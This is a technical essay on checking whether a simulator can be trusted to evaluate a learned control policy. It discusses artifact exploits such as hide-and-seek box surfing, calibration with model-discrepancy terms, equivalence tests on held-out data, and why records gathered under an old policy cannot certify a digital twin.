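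An extreme-condition test sets several inputs to unlikely values and checks that the output is still plausible. For a learned policy, testers should include the extremes that the policy seeks out. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for smaller bodies. The robots shrank to a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and drifted along on the upward force that the simulator applied to correct the overlap. Testing whether the smallest permitted body gains energy from the ground would have targeted this fault. Extreme-condition tests can also reveal omissions. Setting the number of masks in a factory to zero should stop production, but a tester who tries this in the model without masks will find no such number to set.

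Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and checks that the outputs move in the right direction and, if possible, by the right amount. When Chervonyi and colleagues turned on more chillers, their simulated plant got colder, and when they raised the outdoor temperature, the compressors used more power. They also checked a less obvious pattern and found that, in both the simulator and a real plant's records, one chiller is cheaper to run at low load and two are cheaper at high load. The simulated comparison used outdoor temperature as a stand-in for load, so the match is only approximate. They say their checks are not exhaustive.

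A policy's own actions are the most important inputs to its simulator. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) had no accurate simulator of the buildings they wanted to control, so they trained neural networks on plant records to predict the energy use that would follow each choice of settings. The old controller had rarely varied many of its settings, and an early network predicted the records well without using the settings at all. The team exposed this by changing one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted change with what engineers and past data led them to expect. They wrote down a few dozen such relationships and averaged the network's errors on them into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new network. They sometimes accepted a worse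 fit to the records to get better responses to actions. A simulator learned from records can also fail to reflect the effects of actions, and a test of its overall accuracy may miss this.

Analysts can begin comparing the simulator with other models in simple cases that have a known formula. They can also start a second simulator in a sample of the logged states and check whether the policy's actions have the same effects. This finds errors that only one of the programs has.

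In the Turing test for model output, people who know the system try to tell simulated records from real ones. There are no real records of the new policy, and if reviewers compared its simulated records with real ones from the old policy, they might recognise the policy instead of the simulator. A fair test compares simulated and real records of the old policy, from periods when the plant was in states that the new policy favours. With 20 pairs of records, a reviewer who is guessing gets at least 15 right only 2% of the time, so a score of 15 is good evidence of a visible difference. A lower score is weaker evidence that there is no visible difference, because a reviewer who can correctly identify 70% of pairs still has a 58% chance of scoring below 15.

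### Tracing the gain to a mechanism

Every simulator has errors, and most of them have nothing to do with why a particular policy scores well. To find the ones that do, analysts can break the simulated advantage down into single decisions. Let $V_S^{\pi_0}(s)$ be the expected simulated return from state $s$ if the old policy carries on from there. Let $Q_S^{\pi_0}(s,a)$ be the expected return if the simulator takes action $a$ once and the old policy then takes over. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity in reinforcement learning, states that

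$$\Delta_S = E_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(Q_S^{\pi_0}(s_t,a_t) - V_S^{\pi_0}(s_t)\right)\right],$$

where the average is over runs of the new policy. The sum replaces the old policy's decisions with the new policy's one at a time, and the intermediate terms cancel. A simulator that can return to a saved state lets analysts estimate each term by running both continuations from it.

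In the example of the three lots, first-in-first-out returns −8. If the machine runs lot B first and then goes back to first-in-first-out, the order is B, A, C and only C is late, by 5 hours, so the first decision gains 3 hours. Running C before A gains another 5, for a simulated advantage of 8. Once the missing mask is accounted for, the first decision loses 5 hours and the second gains 2, for a real advantage of −3. The analyst should therefore ask what the machine needs to start lot B at hour 0.

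This breakdown can mislead when a strategy takes several unusual steps. The first step may look worthless because the old policy wouldn't follow it with the others, and the later steps then appear to have produced the whole gain. Analysts should look at the full sequence of actions around a large gain before they name its mechanism.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents show how an exploit can be traced to a specific simulator rule. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two simulated teams in an arena with boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to enter them using ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps far away. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games, seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding it to the shelter. The simulator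 let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it took the box along. A person standing on a box could not move it this way because they would have nothing to push against.

A review of these agents after 130 million games would have found locked ramps but no box surfing, so inspectors need to examine the final policy, not an earlier version. Average statistics would not have helped much, because total box movement rose only slightly when surfing began. The hiders responded to surfing by locking every box before they built a shelter, a defence against something that cannot happen outside the simulator. An artifact can therefore shape a policy that does not exploit it. Packt Hub lists other exploits from the same project, including seekers who launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.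 OpenAI's post about the work describes such unintended exploits as quite common.

Once the mechanism is identified, someone who knows the real system can say whether it exists there. Sometimes it does, but the gain is still worthless. When Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, some evolved into tall towers that fell over. The fault was in the reward, and a more accurate simulator would not have fixed it, because a real tower would fall too.

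Sims's swimming creatures, by contrast, exploited the way the program calculated motion. It used Euler's method, which moves everything in a straight line for a short time step and then recalculates the forces. Errors built up when movement was fast, and some creatures gained speed by rapidly twitching small body parts. A frictionless spring shows the size of the effect. Its energy should stay constant, but the simplest version of the method multiplies it at every step by

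$$1 + (\omega h)^2,$$

where $\omega$ is the spring's frequency in radians per second and $h$ is the time step in seconds. At $\omega h = 0.1$, the energy grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. A spring that vibrates twice as fast gains about 50-fold, which explains why a search for speed would favour twitching. Halving the time step cuts the 2.7-fold growth over the same period to 1.6-fold. Reality has no time step, so if a policy's advantage changes much when analysts alter it, part of the advantage is numerical error. The same test works for any other setting that has no real counterpart, such as the tolerance for detecting collisions, and it requires no expert judgement.

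When a mechanism does have a real counterpart, varying its strength in the simulator can turn a vague doubt into an answerable question. Suppose the factory's analysts add the mask to the model but do not know when it becomes free. If it becomes free at hour $m$, the order B, C, A beats first-in-first-out by $8 - m$ hours for $m$ up to 2 and by $12 - 3m$ hours for $m$ between 2 and 5. The advantage disappears at $m = 4$, so the analysts only need to ask the foreman whether other machines hold the mask for longer than four hours.

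Removing a mechanism shows whether the gain depends on it, but not whether the mechanism is an artifact. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit performed worse when he disabled parts that were not connected to it, apparently because it relied on electromagnetic coupling with them. The coupling was real, but the circuit worked only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. A frozen policy can also fail in a changed simulator only because the new situations are unfamiliar. The team should therefore measure both policies again in the corrected simulator and then retrain the new one there.

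In the example, retraining with the mask in the model could find the order C, B, A. The machine finishes C on time, waits two hours for the mask, finishes B three hours late, and finishes A exactly when due. This order beats first-in-first-out by 5 hours, so correcting the artifact could lead to a real improvement that the original search missed.

| Result | What it implies | What it leaves open |
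|---|---|---|
| The frozen policy keeps its gain after the correction | The gain does not depend on the suspected error | Another artifact may produce it |
| The frozen policy loses its gain, but a retrained one recovers some | The old policy depended on the error, and a better one may exist without it | Whether the retrained policy exploits something else |
| Retraining finds no gain | The search found no improvement without the error | Whether a longer or different search would |
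| Retraining finds an equal or larger gain by a new route | A second mechanism is at work | Whether the real system has that mechanism |
| The gain recurs in an independently built simulator | An error peculiar to the first program is a less likely cause | Errors that both programs share |
| The gain disappears in the second simulator | The two programs differ on something that matters | Which of them is right |

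Several rounds of inspection and patching may be necessary. William Punch used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a force model that physicists had vetted well. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists patched the model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 such anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often searches exploit errors or how many rounds a typical project needs.

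A check can also become less useful if the search receives feedback from it. Charles Ofria wanted to remove digital organisms whose mutations made them copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test with fixed inputs. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test. Varying the inputs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A team that retrains after every inspection would benefit from keeping some test conditions out of the training loop.

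A second simulator is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose analysts put the chance that a gain is an artifact at 30%, and a good second simulator would reproduce 90% of real gains and 10% of artifacts. If the gain recurs in the second simulator, the chance that it is an artifact falls to 4.5%. If the second simulator shares many assumptions with the first and would reproduce 60% of artifacts, that chance falls only to 22%. Two factory models built from the same process documents would probably both lack masks. The separate physics model that exposed Singh's three failing policies was also a stand-in for hardware.

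### Packet handling and stale information

Industrial artifacts can be much harder to spot than a surfing seeker. Le and Nikaein (2023), in *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need*, studied one in the software that runs a factory's wireless network. Every hundredth of a second, their policies adjust how many radio slots a vehicle gets for its video stream. To imitate a simulator, Le and Nikaein changed only the rule in the real network software that sets how much data to pack into each transmission. The real software bases this amount on the share of transmissions that fail, while the altered version used a rule based on the industry's 3GPP standard.

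The policy trained on the altered software did well in training but worse when tested on the real software. A third policy, trained by a standard method without limits on its use of slots, became unpredictable when vehicles competed for them. The two researchers report that their own training system, Twin5G, improved service quality by 16% and predictability by 19% over these alternatives. Because the altered software differed from the real software in a single rule, they could attribute the worse performance of the policy trained on it to that rule. An engineer reviewing the altered software would have found a rule based on a published standard and had little reason to object.

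They conclude that developers should train on the real network software instead of a simulator. This removes errors in copying the software's rules, but their tests still used artificial traffic and radio conditions, and they leave errors in those to future work. Their short demonstration shows that one reasonable-looking difference between the simulator and the real software can matter, but it doesn't measure how often such differences matter.

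Simulators also tend to give a policy cleaner information than it will have in use. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* that real network controllers work with delayed and aggregated measurements. Factories have the same problem, so a dispatching policy may choose a lot that another system has just put on hold, or one whose material has not arrived. This never happens in a simulator that updates everything instantly and offers only feasible choices.

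*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) calls such a failure visible if the obstacle was already in the data used for the decision, and hidden if it was not yet there. A visible failure points to the policy or the rules for carrying out its choices, and a hidden one points to slow data, so the distinction helps analysts decide whether to retrain the policy or repair its data supply. The paper proposes a software layer that cancels a pending decision if news of an obstacle arrives in time, and that records the policy's choice, the computer system's response, what physically happened, and any human override.

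They tested it in a simulation of one machine, where each decision took 0.85 time units to go into effect. With moderate delays in the data, a run of roughly 250 jobs had 62 invalid dispatches without the layer, 16 of them visible. With the layer, the visible ones disappeared and 49 invalid dispatches remained. Throughput barely changed. The effect on weighted lateness depended on how quickly updates arrived:

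| Delay in the data | Lateness without the layer | Lateness with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| Medium | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| High | 13.69 | 13.07 |

Hoss and Klarmann tested only two simple rules, earliest-due-date and shortest-processing-time, so their results do not measure how much of a learned policy's advantage would survive deployment. But their design suggests an easy check. Analysts can keep the true and observed states separate in the simulator, delay the observed state by realistic amounts, and measure the learned policy's advantage again. If the advantage shrinks as the delay grows, it depends on information that the plant may not deliver in time.

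### How expert judgement goes wrong

Experts may approve an artifact because it looks sensible. A planner would probably like the order B, C, A, since it follows the due dates. In an experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks chose correctly, so their behaviour raised no concern, but they had almost no internal connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, and the networks reversed their last result. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

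The opposite mistake is to reject a real improvement because it looks wrong. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on a problem in which a program must learn to forward the right input signal. The system evolved a solution that the experimenters thought had too few rules to work. They suspected a bug in the scoring, but the solution passed when they tested every possible case. It was using the order in which the platform evaluated rules as part of its logic. The improvement was real on that platform, though the solution might fail on one that evaluated rules in a different order.

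Something similar happened when the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that expert commentators at first thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake (Fortune, 2019). AlphaGo won the game. A Go program can simulate the rules exactly, so there was no artifact to find, and the experts were judging the move by how people play.

Strangeness is sometimes a good reason to reject a result, however. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, and the results scored very well by a standard geological measure. A specialist said nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them, because they showed chaotic piles of angular rocks. Analysts can check an objection that identifies what is wrong with the result itself, like this one or "the mask is on another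 machine". They can't check "nobody would do it that way", which applies equally to a good new idea.

The cooling controller built by Luo and colleagues might have drawn the second kind of objection. In some conditions it ran the cooling towers harder than the old controller did, which looks wasteful but saved energy overall. The towers sent colder water to the chillers' condensers, where the chillers release heat, and this cut the chillers' power use by more than the extra power the towers used. The team identified this mechanism by regularly comparing the two controllers' decisions. The comparisons also showed that the new controller's constraints wrongly ruled out some useful actions that the old one took. In live tests at two sites, the new controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than the old ones.

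## What do calibration and tests against real data establish?

Inspection can reveal a suspicious mechanism, but measuring how far the simulator's outputs are from the real system's requires records of the real system. Calibration adjusts the simulator's parameters until its outputs match those records. Operational validation compares outputs with records to decide whether the match is close enough. If analysts use the same records for both, a close match proves little, because they have already adjusted the simulator to produce it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore requires validation data that were not used in calibration.

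### Comparing the model with held-out data

The basic procedure, which Sargent calls historical data validation, is to build the model from part of the records and test it on the rest. For a factory, analysts might calibrate on January to March and hold back April. Before they look at April, they choose the outputs to compare and the tolerance for each. Then they run the model with April's load and product mix. Holding back a whole month is better than picking lots at random because lots that queued together share the same congestion, so a random split would put near-copies of the calibration data into the test. If the model fails and the analysts adjust it until it passes, April has become calibration data too, and they need another month for testing.

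Let $\mu_M$ be the mean of some output in the model, such as the wait, and $\mu_R$ its mean in the real system. The analysts want to know $D = \mu_M - \mu_R$. With $n_M$ simulated and $n_R$ real observations, a confidence interval for it is

$$\hat D \;\pm\; t\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_M}+\frac{1}{n_R}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both sets and $t$ is about 2 for 95% confidence. The formula assumes independent and roughly normal observations. Successive waits aren't independent, since one long job delays everything behind it, so analysts average long stretches of operation and treat each average, called a batch mean, as one observation.

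Real data are often so scarce that the interval is too wide to be useful. Sargent reports that analysts therefore mostly compare graphs by eye. Such comparisons can still be informative. *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016) describes a 1970s study that plotted pairs of measures, such as response time against disk accesses, for a real computer and its model. The plots differed because the computer was not scheduling jobs by the rule in its description.

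Analysts without usable records may compare the model with another model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, had an AI agent build factory models and found that every remaining failure was a model that ran normally but gave wrong answers. Only comparison with reference models caught them all. When the agent rebuilt a published model of a welding workshop, the comparison exposed an error in the published model. Once this was corrected, the models agreed within 1%. Such agreement is good evidence that the models are programmed correctly, but it doesn't show that any of them matches the workshop. The paper leaves validation against the real system to the human modeller.

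### Two risks and the burden of proof

A hypothesis test uses the comparison to accept or reject the model. The probability of rejecting a valid model is called the model builder's risk, and the probability of accepting an invalid one is called the model user's risk. Sargent considers it extremely important to keep the model user's risk small.

The traditional test starts from the hypothesis that model and system do not differ, and rejects the model only if the data would be surprising under that hypothesis. At the usual 5% level, it rejects a perfect model 5% of the time. This fixes the builder's risk, that a valid model is rejected, but the user's risk, that an invalid model is accepted, depends on the amount of data. With few records almost any model passes, so a failure to reject is weak evidence of validity. *Model validation using equivalence tests* (Robinson and Froese, 2004) makes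 this objection and proposes an equivalence test instead, which starts from the hypothesis that the model is wrong by at least a margin $\delta$. The model passes only if the 90% confidence interval for $D$ lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. A model whose true error is as large as $\delta$ then passes at most 5% of the time.

In an invented case, one model is perfect and another overstates the mean wait by 20%. The equivalence test uses a margin of 10%, and the standard error is that of the measured difference.

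| Standard error | No-difference test: perfect model passes | No-difference test: 20% error passes | Equivalence test: perfect model passes | Equivalence test: 20% error passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 95% | 73% | never | never |
| 5% | 95% | 2% | 28% | under 1% |
| 2.5% | 95% | under 1% | 98% | under 1% |

A team that wants its model to pass has a reason to collect less data under the no-difference test and more under the equivalence test. The bottom row requires 36 times as much data as the top one. With much more data than that, the no-difference test starts to reject useful models. At a standard error of 0.25%, it has a 98% chance of rejecting a model that is wrong by 1%, though few decisions depend on an error that small.

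Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015) propose a compromise in *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation*. Their test starts from the hypothesis that $D$ lies within the acceptable range, and they plot both risks against the true value of $D$ so that analysts can choose a trade-off before collecting the final data. In their examples, the "real" system is itself a queue with a known answer. Customers arrive every ten minutes on average, and service averages five minutes. The model assumes exponentially distributed service times, while the real ones follow a lognormal distribution with the same mean.

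In one example, real service times vary more than the model assumes, so customers spend an average of 11.8 minutes in the system, compared with 10 in the model. With a tolerance of one minute either way, the test rejects the model. The model passes on the same data when the tolerance allows its average to be up to two minutes too low.

In another example, the real times vary less and the true mean is 9.39 minutes, so the model is within its one-minute tolerance. The measured difference was 0.51 minutes, and the published variances imply a standard error of 0.31. The test accepted the model, but at a setting that would also accept a model off by exactly one minute 30% of the time. A no-difference test would have accepted it too, although the true difference is 0.61 minutes. An equivalence test would have narrowly failed it, because the 90% interval runs from −0.01 to 1.03 minutes, just past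 the tolerance. A stricter limit on the user's risk would therefore have rejected a valid model, even with a large amount of data. The real data, including the warm-up, cover 12,000 customers, or 83 days of continuous operation at one customer every ten minutes.

### A tolerance of 10% and a gain of 4%

Suppose a factory simulator passes an equivalence test on mean waiting time with a margin of 10%, and a learned policy then cuts the simulated wait by 4% compared with a baseline policy. If the simulator can be wrong by 10% in either direction on each policy, the real effect could be anything from a 21% cut to a 17% increase. Accuracy alone would guarantee an improvement only if the simulator were within about 2% on both policies.

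Testing to that standard requires a lot of real data. A model can pass only if the margin exceeds 1.645 times the standard error of the real data, however many simulation runs the analysts make. In the queue just described, batch means had a standard deviation of about one minute. With a margin of 2% of the ten-minute mean, testing one policy would therefore take at least 68 batches of real data, or nearly a year of continuous operation.

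This calculation is pessimistic in two respects. Analysts can remove some of the noise by driving the model with the recorded arrivals instead of random ones (trace-driven simulation). The two policies may also share much of their error, although a test under only one of them cannot show how much.

A more direct test would compare the simulated advantage with a real one, where both policies have been run. The margin within which the two count as equivalent still has to suit the claim. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) examine this problem for language models that predict how people respond to experimental treatments. They point out that a prediction of no effect passes an equivalence test whenever the 90% interval for the real effect lies inside the margin. If a policy's real advantage is 4% with a standard error of 2%, that interval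 ends at 7.3%, so a simulator in which every policy performs identically would pass at a margin of 10%.

This happened often in the data they reanalysed. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the language model GPT-4 passed on 58 of 156 effects from survey experiments, and a constant prediction of zero also passed on 42 of those 58. A predictor with GPT-4's noise but no response to the treatments would have passed on about 61. The evidence that GPT-4 had predicted something came from the 16 effects on which it passed and the zero prediction failed, because the unresponsive predictor would be expected to produce only 1.6 such effects. Shao and colleagues recommend reporting, beside every equivalence result, the margin at which a prediction of zero would start to pass. For a claimed policy gain, that margin would show whether the test could distinguish the simulator from one in which policies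 make no difference.

### Calibration and the discrepancy term

Analysts calibrate a parameter when they cannot measure it directly. *Root Finding and Metamodeling for Rapid and Robust Computer Model Calibration* (2026) includes a small logistics example in which the only records are the times that 100 items spent in a single-server queue. The arrival rate is unknown, so the method runs the simulator at different rates to find the rate at which simulated and observed times match.

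Fitting of this kind assumes that the simulator is right for some value of its parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, dropped the assumption by adding a term for the error that remains at the best-fitting values. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes the observation $z_i$ made under conditions $x_i$ as

$$z_i = \eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i,$$

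where $\eta$ is the simulator's output, $\theta$ its parameters, $\varepsilon_i$ measurement noise, and $\delta(x)$ the model discrepancy, an unknown function of the conditions. (This $\delta$ is unrelated to the margin of an equivalence test.) Structural error belongs in $\delta$. If the analysts leave it out, the fit pushes the structural error into $\theta$.

*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014) uses an imaginary machine that turns effort $x$ into work to show what happens when calibration ignores a simulator's error. The simulator is a straight line, $\eta = \beta x$. The true efficiency $\beta$ is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. O'Hagan's lecture gives the estimates of $\beta$ when analysts ignore friction and measure efforts between 0.1 and 4. The estimate is 0.562 ± 0.029 with 11 observations and 0.571 ± 0.012 with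 91. With unlimited data it would be 0.565, with no uncertainty left. More data therefore make the analysts more certain of a wrong value. That value also depends on the range of efforts they measure, since unlimited data between 2 and 6 would give 0.529. At an effort of 6, outside the first range, a line with slope 0.565 overstates the real output by 13%.

The two researchers then included $\delta$ and modeled it as a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions that assumes only that nearby conditions have similar discrepancies. Predictions within the range of the data became accurate and improved with more data. The estimate of $\beta$ became much less certain, as it should, but still missed the true value. More data did not help predictions at an effort of 6, which is outside that range. This is because, for any $\beta$, some $\delta(x)$ makes the sum match reality perfectly, so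 the data cannot separate the two. They recovered the true $\beta$ only after adding realistic prior knowledge about friction: the discrepancy is zero at zero effort and becomes more negative as effort increases. O'Hagan adds that extrapolation also needs good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

For a learned policy, the conditions $x$ include the policy itself. Records from the old policy can correct the simulator's predictions for the old policy. If the analysts apply the same correction to the new policy, it cancels when they subtract one policy's predicted performance from the other's, and the simulated advantage does not change.

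### A queue that fits for the wrong reason

A queue small enough to solve by hand shows how calibration can produce a perfect fit and a wrong advantage. Customers arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ an hour and one server handles them in order. Service takes $s$ hours on average, with squared coefficient of variation $c^2$, the variance divided by the square of the mean. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before service:

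$$W = \frac{\lambda s^2 (1+c^2)}{2(1-\lambda s)}.$$

In the real system, $s = 0.1$ and $c^2 = 3$, so most jobs are short and a few are very long. At 5 arrivals an hour,

$$W = \frac{5 \times 0.01 \times 4}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.2 \text{ hours}.$$

The simulator assumes exponential service times, for which $c^2 = 1$ and the formula reduces to $W = \lambda m^2/(1-\lambda m)$, where $m$ is the simulated mean service time. The analysts have records of waits but not of service times, so they adjust $m$ until the simulated wait is also 0.2 hours. This requires $5m^2 + m - 0.2 = 0$, so $m = 0.1236$. The fitted mean service time is 24% too long, which offsets the variability missing from the simulator.

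A new policy sends one in five customers elsewhere, which lowers arrivals to 4 an hour. The simulator predicts that the wait will fall by 40%, to 0.121 hours, but it actually falls by 33%, to 0.133 hours. If arrivals instead rise to 8 an hour, the simulator predicts a wait of about 11 hours, but the real wait is 0.8 hours. The error is so large because the simulated server can handle only 8.1 customers an hour, while the real one can handle 10.

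Suppose another team has measured the mean service time correctly but still assumes exponential service. At 5 arrivals per hour, its simulator predicts a wait of 0.1 hours, half the real wait. The team could add 0.1 hours to every prediction or double every prediction. The table compares all three repairs, each of which fits the calibration data perfectly.

| | Wait at 5 arrivals an hour | Wait at 4 | Predicted cut from 5 to 4 | Wait at 8 |
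|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.2 | 0.133 | 33% | 0.8 |
| Service time raised to 0.1236 | 0.2 | 0.121 | 40% | 11.0 |
| Correct service time, 0.1 hours added | 0.2 | 0.167 | 17% | 0.5 |
| Correct service time, wait doubled | 0.2 | 0.133 | 33% | 0.8 |

Doubling works because $c^2$ enters the formula only through the factor $(1+c^2)/2$, which is the same at every arrival rate. The uncorrected simulator therefore predicted the 33% cut exactly, even though its predicted wait was off by half, and calibrating the service time made the predicted cut wrong. The data from 5 arrivals an hour don't favour one repair over another. Choosing between them requires knowing that service times vary, which is the kind of prior knowledge that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan found necessary.

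*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) treats validation as deciding whether a simulator needs a discrepancy term. If the only data were mean waits at one arrival rate, the slow-server simulator would seem not to need one. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding the term when the errors left after calibration form a smooth pattern across conditions. Records from several arrival rates would show such a pattern, since the simulated wait is 9% too short at 4 arrivals an hour and 18% too long at 6. A tolerance of 10% would still pass the simulator at 4 and 5 arrivals an hour, the two rates used in the policy comparison, even though the simulator overstates the cut by 6 points. Checking how often the server is busy would expose the fault sooner, because at 5 arrivals an hour the simulated server is busy 62% of the time and the real one 50%.

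The simulator's errors at high load would distort a search for a better policy. Turning away one of the 8 customers who arrive each hour cuts the simulated wait by 93% but the real wait by only 42%, so a policy trained in the simulator would turn customers away too readily when the queue is busy. Making service times less variable, with $c^2$ reduced from 3 to 1 at the same mean, would halve the real wait, but the simulator has no setting for variability, so no policy could achieve that gain in simulation.

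### Input uncertainty

The analysts could have avoided the slow server by timing the service directly, but would still have had only a finite number of timings. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) distinguishes simulation uncertainty from input uncertainty. Simulation uncertainty is the sampling noise that more runs reduce. Input uncertainty comes from estimating the simulator's arrival and service distributions from limited real data.

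Input uncertainty can be by far the larger of the two. Suppose the analysts use the correct formula with $c^2 = 3$ but estimate the mean service time from 100 timings. The estimate has a standard error of 17%. At 8 arrivals an hour, the true wait is 0.8 hours, but the predicted wait is 0.32 hours if the estimate is one standard error too low and 3.6 hours if it is one standard error too high. With 10,000 timings, the corresponding predictions are 0.72 and 0.89 hours.

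Errors in a simulation's inputs can affect a policy's predicted advantage less than its predicted performance. When the service time is estimated from 100 timings, the predicted wait at 5 arrivals an hour ranges from 0.12 to 0.33 hours. Reducing arrivals to 4 an hour is predicted to cut that wait by 30% to 38%, a narrower range because the same error in the service time affects both waits. Analysts should therefore calculate input uncertainty for the advantage, using the same inputs for both policies in each calculation.

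A common way to do this is the bootstrap. The analysts draw a new set of timings at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, re-estimate the inputs, rerun both policies, and repeat the procedure many times. The spread of the resulting advantages shows how much they depend on which timings were recorded. Because this takes many runs, *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) replaces most of them with a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and includes the metamodel's error in the interval.

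These methods quantify parameter error, assuming the rest of the simulator is right. If the analysts fit an exponential distribution to each new set of timings, every repetition has $c^2 = 1$ and the interval leaves out the error from the wrong shape. The 2019 framework avoids fixing the shape in advance because standard distributions often miss features such as skewness or several peaks. But no choice of distribution will add a missing mask. O'Hagan's later lecture, *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (2016), treats structural uncertainty as a quantity that analysts have to estimate separately from input uncertainty.

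### Which claims a good fit supports

A close match to the calibration data shows only that some parameter values reproduce those data. Passing an equivalence test on held-out data justifies forecasts of the tested output, to within the test's margin, as long as the policy and conditions don't change. That is enough for many purposes, such as predicting next month's waits at the present volume. If the model also passes at several loads, forecasts for loads in between are reasonable. Forecasts for loads heavier than those tested rely on the simulator's structure alone.

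Analysts need to test a simulated advantage separately. If the plant has run two dispatching rules in the past, they can check whether the simulated difference between the rules matches the real one to within a margin well below the gain they want to claim. This comparison works only if nothing else important changed between the two periods. A pass would support the simulator's ranking of those two rules and, less firmly, of rules that keep the plant in similar states. A learned policy may lead the plant into other states, where an error like the missing mask could still turn its simulated gain into a real loss.

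## Can data gathered under the old policy vouch for a new one?

Analysts calibrate and test a simulator with records of what happened under an earlier policy, but a team that wants to deploy a new policy has to predict what will happen when a different rule makes the decisions. In statistics, an intervention imposes an action regardless of what the old policy would have chosen. A case's potential outcome for an action is the outcome it would have under that action. Each case has one for every available action, but the records contain only the one for the action taken.

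*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads brake gently, but the data do not include the age of the pads. As an example with invented numbers, suppose each stop is scored from 0 to 1. In the 60% of cars with new pads, drivers brake hard and average 0.7. In the other 40%, drivers brake gently and average 0.5, but would average 0.2 if they braked hard. The records then show an average of 0.7 for hard braking, but a policy that braked hard in every car would average $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

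A twin that models only new pads predicts 0.7 and matches the records perfectly, while a correct twin predicts 0.5 and appears wrong. The age of the pads is a confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. Testing on held-out data would not expose the faulty twin, since the same drivers would make the same choices in the held-out month. The old policy averages 0.62 over the whole fleet, so the faulty twin's prediction implies a gain of 0.08 from always braking hard, while the real effect is a loss of 0.12. A factory has such a confounder whenever a foreman overrides the dispatching rule for a reason nobody records.

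### Why records cannot certify a twin

Cornish and colleagues call a twin interventionally correct if its trajectories have the same distribution as real ones would have under any sequence of actions that somebody imposed, from any starting point. In symbols, for every starting observation $x_0$ and every action sequence $a_{1:T}$,

$$\hat X_{1:T}(x_0, a_{1:T}) \;\text{ has the distribution of }\; X_{1:T}(a_{1:T}) \;\text{ given }\; X_0 = x_0,$$

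where $\hat X$ is the twin's output and $X(a)$ the real potential outcome. Such a twin need not predict any single run. But its distributions would also be right for every policy that chooses actions from past observations, so every simulated advantage would equal the real one. Comparing two policies requires less than this, since shared errors cancel. The definition describes a simulator that people could safely search for new policies.

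Without further assumptions, no amount of recorded data can establish that a twin is correct. The proof considers an action that the old policy sometimes passed over and constructs a second world with the same records as the real one. In the second world, everyone who received the action has the same outcome as before, but everyone else would have had some fixed outcome if they had received it. Nobody observed those outcomes, so the records don't change, but the action's effects have a different distribution. A twin that is correct in one world is therefore wrong in the other. In the fleet, for example, the records would be the same whether hard braking on old pads scores 0.2 or 0.7.

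The usual response is to assume no unmeasured confounding, meaning that whoever chose the actions relied only on recorded information, plus perhaps some unrelated randomness. A randomised trial guarantees this. Cornish and colleagues show that it also holds if the recorded history and the action fully determine the next observation, which may be reasonable for some physical systems. In other settings, they think the assumption is rarely true.

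When a learned policy replaces an automatic rule, the old records are unconfounded if a computer did all the dispatching and logged every input it used. But a fixed rule always does the same thing in the same situation, so its records don't show how the alternatives would have worked. Human dispatchers try more alternatives, but often for reasons that the records omit, so their records may be confounded.

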